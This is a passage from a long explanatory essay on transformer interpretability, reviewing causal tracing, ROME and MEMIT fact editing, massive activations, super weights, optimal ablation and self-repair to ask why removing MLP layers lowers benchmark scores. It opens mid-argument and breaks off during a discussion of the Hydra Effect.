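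Suppose researchers restore the state after block 5. The MLP layers in blocks 6 and above would normally receive a clean vector and respond to it, but in the modified run they can't. If "Seattle" still recovers, the state after block 5 was enough, and if it doesn't, those MLP layers needed to process that state first.

Once the MLP layers were frozen, restoring a state no longer helped in the lowest blocks but helped about as much as before in the higher ones. So somewhere in between, the MLP layers turn a vector that only identifies the subject into one that the rest of the network can use to answer. Freezing the attention layers in the same way produced no such change from low blocks to high ones. This comparison matters because the frozen outputs add noise from the corrupted run to the stream, which alone could spoil the recovery. If noise were the whole explanation, we might expect freezing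 the attention layers to produce a similar pattern.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, repeated the test on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 blocks. The gap between the normal and frozen runs shrank after block 8, and they took the MLP layers in blocks 3 to 8 to be the critical ones. The usual name, "middle layers", is imprecise, because these layers are in the first third of the network and the best sites in GPT-2 XL, at blocks 15 and 17 of 48, are also only about a third of the way up.

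### Writing a new fact into one matrix

Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis to explain these results. Under this hypothesis, when the model reaches the last token of a subject's name, each middle MLP layer takes in a vector that identifies the subject and adds memorised properties of that subject. These additions accumulate in the stream, and higher attention layers copy the result to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that a given fact could equally be stored in any one of these MLP layers.

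If that is right, it should be possible to give the model a new fact by changing a single MLP layer. Their method for doing so is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It leaves W₁ alone and treats W₂ as the memory, with the activity of all the layer's neurons together as the key. This differs from the earlier picture of one key per neuron. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME replaces W₂ (here just W) with

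Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

- k\* is the neuron activity that stands for the subject. The researchers record it at the last token of "Space Needle" and average it over 50 short random openings, so that it doesn't depend on the words before the name.
- v\*, which enters through Λ, is the output that the layer should give for k\*. They find it by a gradient search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty if the model starts to complete "Space Needle is a" differently.
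- C describes which neurons tend to be active together on ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse steers the change away from patterns of activity that many other texts share.
- Λ is the difference between the wanted output and the present one, v\* − Wk\*, divided by the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*.

With that choice of Λ, the new matrix gives exactly the wanted output for the Space Needle:

Ŵk\* = Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*

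For any other neuron activity k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, C is the identity matrix, and k\* is (1, 0). A subject with activity (0, 1) isn't affected, because the product is 0. A subject with activity (0.5, 0.9) gets half the change, and the model may start to place that landmark in Paris too. How well an edit stays confined to one subject therefore depends on how distinct the subjects' activities are at that layer.

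Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on 10,000 facts from zsRE, a set of factual questions. GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer in 22.2% of cases before editing and 99.8% after. Accuracy on an unrelated fact was 24.2% both times. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 99.6%. Meng and colleagues also point out that a randomly chosen unrelated fact is unlikely to reveal much damage. CounterFact is a harder test because the new facts are false. It includes rephrased prompts and "neighbours", which are other subjects for which the old answer is still correct, such as another landmark in Seattle.

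| Model and edit | New answer preferred | New answer preferred when rephrased | Old answer kept for neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

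These scores only test whether the model gives one answer a higher probability than the other. ROME's results are still impressive because it did well on both reworded prompts and neighbours. Plain fine-tuning spread the new answer to most of the neighbours, and fine-tuning with a cap often failed when the wording changed.

The edits also affect longer passages that the model writes. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, it described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, but it still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, as it had wrongly done before the edit. The edits only work in one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". We would expect this if the model looks up its memory by subject.

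Edits generalised best when they targeted the last subject token in the middle of the network, peaking at the 18th layer. This fits the average tracing results, although tracing may not predict the best place to edit a particular fact. A successful edit also doesn't show what the layer held before the edit, because the search for v\* finds whatever output will make later layers produce "Paris".

### Ten thousand facts at once

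A single edit could work only because it disturbs the model so little. If the layers are a memory, they should be able to take many new entries, and Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues developed a second method, MEMIT, to see how many.

MEMIT spreads each new fact over all the critical MLP layers. For GPT-J, it first finds the vector that the stream should contain after block 8 for the model to give the new answer. It then edits the layers from the bottom up. The MLP layer in block 3 supplies a sixth of the change needed to reach that vector, the one in block 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until block 8 supplies the rest. If each edit has its intended effect, the layers contribute about equally.

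After MEMIT made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the prompt was rephrased. It preferred the original answer for 73.7% of neighbouring subjects, compared with 83.5% before any edits. Making 10,000 successive edits to one layer with ROME brought all three figures to about 50%, which is chance level. On zsRE, the same number of ROME edits reduced accuracy on unrelated facts from 27.0% to 0.9%, while MEMIT left it at 26.6%.

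This is better evidence for the memory view than a single edit, because the MLP layers that tracing identified can take in thousands of new facts without much harm to the old ones. The difference between the methods also suggests that spreading facts over several layers works better than putting them all in one, which agrees with the finding that restoring one MLP layer's output has almost no effect.

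The paper explicitly defines facts narrowly, excluding mathematical, linguistic and procedural knowledge, and reasoning about space and time. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the same layers store how to multiply or form a plural.

### Silencing the MLP layers at the subject

The experiment closest to dropping a layer takes facts away, whereas editing adds them and tracing restores them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each, all of which the model answered correctly.

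They first read the stream at the last subject token. Passing it through the model's output matrix ranks the tokens, and for "Iron Man" the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the top 50 tokens also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. This share, which they call the attributes rate, rises through the network to nearly 50%. The prompt's own words can't explain the rise, because averaging the starting vectors of the subject's tokens gives a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL.

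Next they set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero, at the last subject token only, and measured the attributes rate at block 40. Zeroing early MLP layers cut the rate by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. Without the early MLP layers' output at "Iron Man", the model doesn't assemble most of the information about Iron Man that it normally would.

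This amounts to dropping the layers at a single position, so it is the most direct link between the tracing and dropping experiments. But, as usual with zeroing, a stream that lacks ten layers' additions may be so unusual that the output matrix can't decode it properly. Geva and colleagues didn't check whether other kinds of information, such as the subject's grammatical number, survived any better. The comparison with attention layers helps only partly, because the MLP layers may simply add more to the stream at that position.

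Their results on attention give the memory view mixed support. When they prevented the end of the prompt from attending to the subject in the middle and upper blocks, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%, so attention does carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt, as the view requires. But for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's update at the last position had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers.

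But the attention layers helped select the answer rather than just copying a finished one. Just before the transfer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens the subject's vector favoured, and the attention layer moved it to first place. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head already linked the subject to the answer. Geva and colleagues conclude that attention layers encode some facts too. The number may depend on the model, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that factual associations in Qwen-based models are more concentrated in attention layers than in MLP layers.

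### Building an MLP layer that holds facts

In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), a group at Stanford, worked out how to build an MLP layer that stores a given list of facts, rather than searching for facts in a trained model.

In this work, a fact is a link from a key vector to a value vector, for example from "France" to "Paris". A layer stores a list of facts if its output for every key has a larger dot product with the right value than with any wrong one. The number of weights a layer needs to store F facts grows in proportion to F log F. The logarithm arises because picking one answer out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, and one out of a million about 20. No method can beat this rate of growth, and the construction achieves it when the value vectors are well spread.

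The follow-up by Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), *MLPs are Hebbians*, uses a simpler recipe that makes it easier to see how one layer can hold so much. Its output is roughly a sum over all stored facts:

MLP(x) ≈ v₁ (k₁·x)² + v₂ (k₂·x)² + … + v_F (k_F·x)²

If x is the key for France and all keys have length 1, the value "Paris" gets weight 1. A value whose key has a dot product of 0.1 with France's gets weight 0.01. With enough facts, these small contributions add up and can outweigh the right answer, so the layer needs more neurons. Inside a transformer, the right answer also has to outweigh the others by a clear margin, because the key that comes from the attention layer is slightly noisy.

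The group then tried swapping. They trained a transformer with a single block on artificial text about books and their authors, with a frozen MLP layer that already stored who wrote what. Afterwards they replaced the whole MLP layer with another that stored a revised list, and didn't retrain anything. With 10% of the facts changed, the model scored 0.999 on a scale that combines the success of the edits, rephrasings and untouched facts. AlphaEdit, the strongest existing editing method in the comparison, scored 0.550. Perplexity on the rest of the text rose by only 2%. In this small model, then, the facts are in the MLP layer and most other abilities aren't. (The layers in this test got their facts from separate training. Layers built by formula also worked, with scores above 0.98.)

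This shows that an MLP layer can be a replaceable store of facts, but not that ordinary language models use theirs this way, and the changes needed to get the result suggest that they might not. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues explain that a transformer relied on the MLP's facts in their recall task only after they made several changes. They removed the residual connections so that information couldn't bypass the MLP layer, and they fixed two of the attention layer's matrices so that it couldn't memorise the facts itself. Ordinary models have neither restriction. The researchers say that their analysis covers constructed MLPs in one-block models and that they leave pretrained models for later work.

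### From stored facts to dropped layers

None of these papers was written to explain why dropping MLP layers lowers benchmark scores. The explanation needs one more step, roughly as follows.

When the model processes a subject, its MLP layers add the information they have stored about it. Removing one of those layers removes its stored information, and nothing else in the model can supply what was stored only there. Attention layers can more easily substitute for one another. In GPT-2 XL, an average of about two attention layers per prompt wrote the final answer at the last position, so if one is missing, another can often do the same. Since benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC require a lot of knowledge, removing MLP layers should lower a model's scores more than removing the same number of attention layers.

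This argument is reasonable and predicts the asymmetry, but the larger size of MLP layers predicts it too. The damage supports the memory view in particular only if it follows the pattern we would expect from losing stored facts.

Most importantly, the damage should be selective. A model that has lost the relevant MLP layers should fail at trivia questions and CounterFact statements but still be able to answer from a passage in the prompt. For example, it should fail to recall that the Space Needle is in Seattle, but still answer that the made-up Harlow Tower is in Leeds if the prompt says so. Arithmetic and grammar should mostly survive, since the evidence that MLP layers store facts doesn't involve either. The errors should also look like forgetting. When asked which city the Space Needle is in, the model should name a wrong city in a normal sentence, because it can still identify what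 kind of answer the question calls for. Gibberish would mean that removing the layers had damaged more than factual memory.

The damage should also be greatest when the dropped layers are in the stretch from the early blocks to the middle of the network. It should be small near the top, where the severed-MLP test showed that the subject's vector no longer depends much on the MLP layers. Because the lookup happens at the subject, dropping MLP layers only at the last subject token should hurt recall nearly as much as dropping the same layers at every token.

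The view gives a less definite prediction of how recall should decline as more layers are removed. If each fact is spread over many MLP layers, as the ten-layer windows suggest, removing one layer should slightly lower the model's confidence in almost every fact, with larger losses only when several neighbouring layers are missing. If each fact is stored in a single layer, which the conjecture about storage allows, removing a layer should erase one set of facts and leave the others intact. The average score could be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires tracking individual facts as layers are removed.

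Retraining the damaged model can also test this view. A few steps of training on text that never mentions the Space Needle can help the remaining layers adjust to the missing ones, but can't teach the model where the tower is. If the model then gives the correct location again, the fact was still in its weights.

The dropping results so far don't fit these predictions well, since removing 16 MLP layers hurt Llama-2-70B's performance on BoolQ but not on MMLU. Defenders of the memory view can reply that the dropped layers were mostly deep ones, which they think store few facts. But if those layers held few facts, then lost facts can't be the main reason the scores fell, so the dropping results aren't evidence for the memory view.

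## The view that the damage is lost general processing

On a second view, removing MLP layers does damage mainly because these layers do work that every task needs, such as keeping the residual stream in a state that later layers can use. If so, a model without them should get worse at recall, reading, arithmetic and grammar together. Some stored facts may also be lost, but they would be a small part of the damage. The clearest evidence for this view is a handful of very large values in the residual streams of many models.

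### A few enormous numbers

In Llama-2-7B, a typical entry of the stream has a size of about 0.2, but *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few entries reach sizes of up to about 2,600. At most four of these massive activations appear in any text, always in entries 1415 and 2533 of the vector and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly in the output of the second block, hardly change through most of the network, and shrink in the last few blocks. Many other models have them too. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Gemma-3 they grew too large for a common 16-bit number format.

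These values are nearly the same whatever the text is about. The largest value averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. To test whether the model needs these values, Sun and colleagues overwrote them once, in the block where they first appear, and let the model continue as normal. They then measured average accuracy on BoolQ, PIQA, WinoGrande and the two sets of ARC questions, where guessing would average 40%.

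| Massive values | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.95% | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | 36.75% | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 68.94% | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary entries to zero made no difference.

Benchmark scores can collapse without any loss of stored facts. A number that is the same for the Space Needle and the Louvre contains no information about which city the model should name. The experiment also left every weight in place, so whatever facts the weights held were still there when accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

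### How a constant steers attention

The model needs these numbers because an attention head has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to fetch. At each position, the head scores every available token, then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, so the weights can't all be zero.

The massive values let an attention head direct its attention where it does no harm. Before each attention layer, normalisation rescales the vector at every position. At the first token, two entries are so much larger than the rest that the rescaled vector is almost the same for every text. Sun and colleagues found that the attention scores between other tokens are mostly negative, while their scores for the first token are slightly positive, so the first token receives most of the attention. The vector the head retrieves from it is also nearly constant, and works much like the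 fixed b₂ in the MLP formula.

Suppose an attention head scores the first token at 1 and ten other tokens at −4 each. The first token gets 94% of the attention, and the other ten share 6%. If the massive values disappear and the first token's score also falls to −4, each token gets 9%, so the ten ordinary tokens now get 91% of the attention. This happens in many heads at once.

Models may learn this mechanism only because the standard design lacks a better alternative. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model in which each attention head had an extra learned target for unwanted attention. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive values. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists newer models with similar changes. GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have learned attention biases, and LongCat-Flash was trained with a penalty that suppresses massive values.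 If the general-processing view is right about the mechanism, removing early MLP layers should do less harm in such models.

### One weight out of seven billion

Sun and colleagues traced the massive values to particular blocks, which contain attention layers as well as MLP layers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) narrowed the search to single weights in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*. They reported that removing just one weight can raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.

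According to a summary by Apple, where the researchers worked, these "super weights" are in W₂, the second matrix of an MLP layer, usually in an early block. The one in Llama-2-7B connects neuron 7890 to stream entry 2533 in the second block. Sun and colleagues had identified the same block, and 2533 was one of their two entries. The two papers also agree on the block (the fourth) and an entry (4743) in Llama-2-13B. So an MLP layer produces at least some of the massive values.

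In the original Llama-7B, removing the single super weight stopped the model from producing meaningful text, while removing thousands of other outlier weights, including larger ones, did only slight damage. One weight among seven billion can't contain the model's knowledge. The errors also don't look like forgetting. A model that had only lost the location of the Space Needle should name the wrong city, but a model without its super weight gives much more probability to words such as "the" and less to content words. Some models have several super weights (OLMo-7B has four), and removing just one of them may do less damage.

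Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, explain how one MLP layer can produce such a jump. They found that a single entry of the layer's input controls whether the massive values appear. A gated MLP multiplies two quantities computed from the same input. When the controlling entry is large enough, both quantities grow in proportion to it, so doubling the entry roughly quadruples their product, and with it the layer's output. The output is then a mixture of a few columns of W₂, which already have the shape of the massive values.

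In mixture-of-experts models, a few of the small MLPs, called experts, do this job. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) removed these few from three models and measured the effect on each task. Removing random experts instead changed the average scores by at most 0.24%.

| Model | Experts removed | GSM8K | MMLU | HellaSwag | BoolQ | ARC-Easy |
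|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 89.6 → 42.4 | 77.8 → 56.0 | 59.6 → 39.3 | 88.7 → 70.7 | 79.5 → 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 37.8 → 9.8 | 55.0 → 41.8 | 58.8 → 43.7 | 79.8 → 68.6 | 78.4 → 54.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 57.3 → 24.3 | 67.8 → 42.5 | 64.9 → 50.6 | 85.0 → 75.7 | 84.3 → 64.4 |

The damage is broad, as this view predicts, but uneven. Maths scores fall most in relative terms in all three models. Qwen3 loses almost nothing on ARC-Easy, while the other two lose around 20 points or more. The large loss on maths may partly reflect the length of the answers, because an early mistake can spoil the rest of a worked solution. The results for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, are consistent with that. Removing ten of its experts raised perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, but its average on five hard tests of science, maths and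 coding fell from 75.6 to 1.8. It scored 5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. A model that had lost only its knowledge of science would still guess right about a quarter of the time, so DeepSeek-R1 must often have failed to give a usable answer.

All of this is compatible with the memory view. In Llama-2-7B, the super weight belongs to one of the 11,008 neurons in its layer, so the other neurons could still store facts. An MLP layer also processes each position separately, so it could produce a constant at the first token and retrieve a fact about the Space Needle a few tokens later.

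The massive values also can't explain most of the results of dropping layers. He and colleagues and Tyukin and colleagues mainly removed deeper layers, which don't create these values. Losing the values could explain a sudden collapse after the removal of an early layer, but the general-processing view needs another explanation for a loss of six points after the removal of eight deep layers.

### Inputs from outside training

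The other explanation is that removing any layer, early or late, gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training. *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson, distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm.

1. *Deletion* removes information about the text that later layers would have used.
2. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information. The replacement may make the model treat the text as a different one, or it may conflict with the rest of the stream and produce a state that never occurred in training.

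If a dropped MLP layer held facts, losing them would count as deletion. Spoofing could lower a score even if the layer had contributed nothing specific to the text. The damage from zeroing the massive values is almost all due to spoofing, since replacing them with their averages removes just as much information about the text but does not lower the score.

To estimate how much of the damage is spoofing in general, Li and Janson compared other replacements with their least harmful constant:

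a\* = the constant a with the lowest average loss over all texts

Here the loss measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the original model's. Zeros, averages and values from a random other text don't depend on the current text, so each of them removes all the component's information about it. None can give a lower average loss than a\*, because constants drawn at random can't beat the best constant on average. Any additional loss must therefore come from spoofing. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace how models work, has adopted the technique, starting from the component's average output and adjusting it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

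Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They replaced one attention head or MLP layer at a time. For the median component, using the optimised constant did 11.1% as much damage as using zeros, 33.0% as much as using the average and 17.7% as much as using a value from another text. So about eight ninths of the damage from zeroing a typical component was spoofing, perhaps more, since even the best constant may cause a little spoofing.

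Zeroing also ranked the components poorly by importance. Li and Janson compared each method with replacing a component's output by its output on the same sentence with different names, which keeps most of the stream normal. The ranking from optimised constants had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from this replacement, but the ranking from zeroing had a correlation of only 0.590. Zeroing can therefore make the wrong components look important, as well as exaggerate the importance of components in general.

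Dropping a layer also zeroes its output, so some of the lost benchmark points are probably due to spoofing too. How many can't be estimated from the 11.1% figure, which comes from a small model, one task and one component at a time. Removing eight whole layers disturbs the stream much more. The task also doesn't require stored facts, because both names are in the sentence, so deletion might account for a larger share of the loss on trivia questions.

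Most of the evidence for the memory view doesn't depend on zeroing. Meng and colleagues restored clean states and rewrote weights, and when they froze MLP layers they compared the result with freezing attention layers. Their tracing did use random noise to hide the subject's name, and noise can also cause errors in later layers. Li and Janson therefore repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL with an optimised constant in place of the noise. With noise, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token, around the middle of the network, seemed to recover an average of 7.0% of the lost probability. With the constant, the average was only 1.7%. But restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% with the constant, compared with a best result of 20.2% with noise. For attention layers, then, the cleaner method gave a sharper location for recall. The objection applies more strongly to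 *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations*, in which Geva and colleagues zeroed ten layers at a time.

Researchers could also test this distinction by replacing the outputs of the same eight MLP layers, first with zeros and then with an optimised constant for each layer. Any points regained with the constants couldn't have been lost because facts were removed, since a constant is the same for every prompt and can't supply the location of the Space Needle for one and the Louvre for another.

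### MLP layers and grammar

If MLP layers are general-purpose, the methods that seem to find facts in them should also find other things. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied those methods to grammar. Earlier researchers had used a gradient-based score to identify "knowledge neurons", the few MLP neurons that most affect the answer to a factual prompt. Niu and colleagues used the same score to look for neurons that affect the choice between "this horse" and "these horses" in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words.

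They found one neuron for plurals and another for singulars. The plural neuron turned up for every pair with "these" or "those". Silencing it made plural words such as "two" and "several" less likely, and most singular ones more likely. But it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that usually appears with plural nouns but is grammatical with singular ones too ("scattered rioting"). The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Silencing the neurons also had a modest effect, changing the model's choice in only 5.2% of cases in the most affected set of sentences. The grammar neurons were mostly in the top layers of BERT, where the earlier researchers had found the neurons for facts.

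Niu and colleagues also ran causal tracing on GPT-2 XL. For facts, they reproduced the average pattern of Meng and colleagues, with MLP layers active early and attention layers late, but also found a weaker MLP effect late in the network. For agreement between a determiner and its noun, as in "these horses", the pattern disappeared. For agreement between a subject and its verb, it nearly reversed. The attention effect was strongest around block 25, and the MLP effect was strongest in blocks 30 to 35, later than the layers that tracing links to facts.

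Removing MLP layers in the upper half of such a model should therefore damage its grammar, even if its stored facts are unaffected. Bad grammar could lower scores on almost any test, especially tests that compare the probabilities of whole sentences.

Niu and colleagues go further and argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", complex regularities in which tokens follow which, rather than knowledge. As evidence, they show that ROME's edits are narrow. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". An edit to grammar that made the model write "the authors near the taxi drivers is" was just as narrow, since "the pilots near the taxi drivers" still took a plural verb.

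The dispute is partly about what counts as knowledge. If knowing that Ottawa is Canada's capital requires knowing that Canada's capital is Ottawa, then what ROME edits isn't knowledge. But the memory view needs only factual associations, which can run in one direction. A layer full of token patterns could include the one that leads from "Space Needle" to "Seattle", and removing it would still make the model fail a question about where the Space Needle is. The grammar results are a stronger objection because they show that the same kind of layer, found with the same tools, also has functions unrelated to facts, though they don't show that any one layer has only such functions.

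### What the last MLP layer does

The most direct claim against stored facts comes from *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), which studied the last of GPT-2 Small's 12 MLP layers. Balogh could describe the role of 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons. These 27 seem to respond to how predictable the next word is and adjust the prediction accordingly. Some make common words such as "the" and "in" more likely, while others suppress wrong candidates or respond to the ends of paragraphs and clauses.

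To find out whether the remaining neurons hold facts, Balogh used 160 factual prompts in 15 categories. For each prompt, he added up the neurons' contributions, starting with the largest, and checked whether the sum ranked the right answer among its top ten tokens. The right answer made the top ten for only 18 prompts (11%), and its median rank was 1,905. The successes were mostly phrases with few possible endings, such as "300,000 km per", for which "second" ranked first. "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for France.

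Balogh also applied the "knowledge neuron" score to this layer. On average, 7.3 of the 20 top-scoring neurons for each prompt belonged to his group of 27, and mostly the same ones came up whatever the fact was. Silencing the top 20 raised the probability of the right answer by eight percentage points, whereas silencing neurons that stored the answer should have lowered it.

These results make it unlikely that this layer stores many facts. They provide little evidence about the middle layers, and Balogh accepts the finding by Geva and colleagues that MLP layers there promote correct attributes of a subject. He argues that the stream already contains a nearly complete prediction by the last layer, and all that remains is to determine whether to correct it. His claim that the facts reach this layer through attention is less well supported, because the stream also contains the outputs of the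 eleven earlier MLP layers.

So *Darkness Visible* does little to weaken the memory view, which never included the claim that facts are stored in the last layer. The paper matters more for interpreting the dropping experiments, which often remove layers near the top. If the late MLP layers of larger models also correct predictions instead of supplying facts, removing them would make the model worse at choosing between candidates it still has. This is a guess based on one layer of a 124-million-parameter model. Balogh predicts that deeper GPT-2 models will have the same structure in their final MLP layer, but he found nothing like it in the other 11 MLP layers of GPT-2 Small.

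### What general damage would look like

If the general-processing view is right, removing MLP layers should hurt tasks that need no stored facts about as much as tasks that do. A damaged model should have trouble answering where the Harlow Tower is even when the passage states its location. It should also make grammatical errors, repeat itself or give too much probability to common words, rather than give high probability to the wrong city.

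Broad damage can't mean equal damage, though, because removing super experts causes uneven losses. Without some limit on how uneven the damage may be, the view could fit almost any set of scores.

The two views also differ on which layers should cause the worst damage when removed. On this view, they are the first layers, because all later layers depend on their output, and the layers that create the massive values, particularly the second block in Llama-2-7B. On the memory view, recall should suffer most across a wider range of layers, from the early blocks to the middle. These ranges overlap, so finding that early MLP layers matter most wouldn't settle the question unless the damage was also specific to facts.

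Most of the loss should also be repairable without teaching the model any facts. Replacing the missing output with a well-chosen constant should recover part of it. Healing, a short round of fine-tuning after the removal, should recover more. If healing restores the model's reading comprehension and arithmetic but the model still can't give the Space Needle's location, this view doesn't explain the loss of that fact.

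## The view that removing layers cannot show where facts are stored

On both the memory view and the general-processing view, the damage from dropping layers is evidence about what those layers do. A third view, which is about method and favors neither of them, is that removing a layer shows only how well the rest of the model works without it. A model can depend on a layer that stores no facts, and it can still produce a fact after a layer that stores it is removed.

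If this objection is right, the sixth premise fails, because damage from removing a layer doesn't show that the layer stores facts. But the objection also limits what causal tracing can show, so it favors neither side.

### Necessary and sufficient

Removing a layer tests whether it is necessary, meaning that the model can't give the right answer without it. Tracing tests whether a state is sufficient, meaning that restoring it brings back the right answer after noise has hidden the subject. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

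They illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next block turns the combination into "Prize". Breaking either the head or the neuron stops the answer, so both are necessary. But if random words replace "Nobel" and "Peace", restoring the head's output isn't enough to recover "Prize", because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace". Restoring the neuron is enough, because its value from the original prompt already reflects both words.

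The two methods also intervene at different places in the text. Meng and colleagues found their early MLP effect at one position, the last token of the subject's name. Dropping a layer removes its output at every position. In a 200-token BoolQ passage, that means all 200 tokens, only a few of which end a name. The damage therefore includes the loss of whatever the layer was doing at other tokens, such as verbs and commas.

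Finally, tracing can only find parts of the model whose output changes when noise hides the subject. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping internal states between them can identify which parts distinguish the two politicians, but not which parts determine that the answer should be a country, because those parts do the same thing on both prompts. Removing a layer eliminates both kinds of contribution for every input.

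### Four small models

A toy example makes the consequences easier to see. Suppose a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 90% when asked where the Space Needle is. If the information about Seattle never reaches the end of the prompt, the model guesses among cities and gives "Seattle" 10%. Hiding the subject with noise also lowers the probability to 10%. Four versions of this model differ in how they produce the answer:

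- *One copy.* Layer A recognises the Space Needle and adds "Seattle" to the stream.
- *Two copies.* Layers A and B both do this, and either one is enough.
- *A sequence.* Layer A adds a code for the landmark. Layer B adds "Seattle", but only if it receives both the code and the clean name.
- *A constant.* Layer A holds the fact. Layer C adds the same vector to every text, and later layers produce nonsense without it.

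The table shows the probability of "Seattle" after each intervention. Dropping starts from the clean prompt, where the probability is 90%, and tracing starts from the noisy prompt, where it is 10%.

| Version | Layer | After dropping it | After restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | A | 10% | 90% |
| Two copies | A or B alone | 90% | 90% |
| | A and B together | 10% | 90% |
| A sequence | A | 10% | 10% |
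| | B | 10% | 90% |
| A constant | A | 10% | 90% |
| | C | 0% | 10% |

The methods agree about every layer only in the one-copy model. With two copies, restoring either layer that holds a copy fully recovers the answer, while removing either one alone has no effect. Testing pairs of layers would reveal the copies, but a model with 32 MLP layers has 496 pairs and over four billion combinations of layers. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this problem to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one child had thrown, yet it would be odd to say that neither rock broke it.

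In the sequence, dropping identifies both layers and tracing identifies only B. If B needed only the code, and not the clean name as well, restoring A would also bring back "Seattle", and both methods would identify both layers. But A's weights link a name to a code and contain nothing about Seattle, so even if the methods agreed completely, they wouldn't show which layer holds the city.

Tracing can't detect layer C because the noise doesn't change C's output, so restoring the clean output replaces a vector with an identical one. Dropping C ruins this answer and all the others, so a ranking by damage would put C above the layer that holds the fact. The massive values in Llama-2-7B are close to this case. A simple way to recognise such a layer is to replace its output with its average, which for C would leave the probability at 90%.

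Mueller accepts that in real neural networks, several causes usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. If one copy gave 70% and two gave 90%, removing either would lower the result by 20 points. That drop would understate the copy's importance but not hide it. He also notes that nobody had yet demonstrated truly simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. There is much better evidence for a related arrangement, in which one part of the model does more when another fails.

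### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. They replaced one layer's output at the last token with the same layer's output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's top answer. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

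They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they replace that output and let the later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

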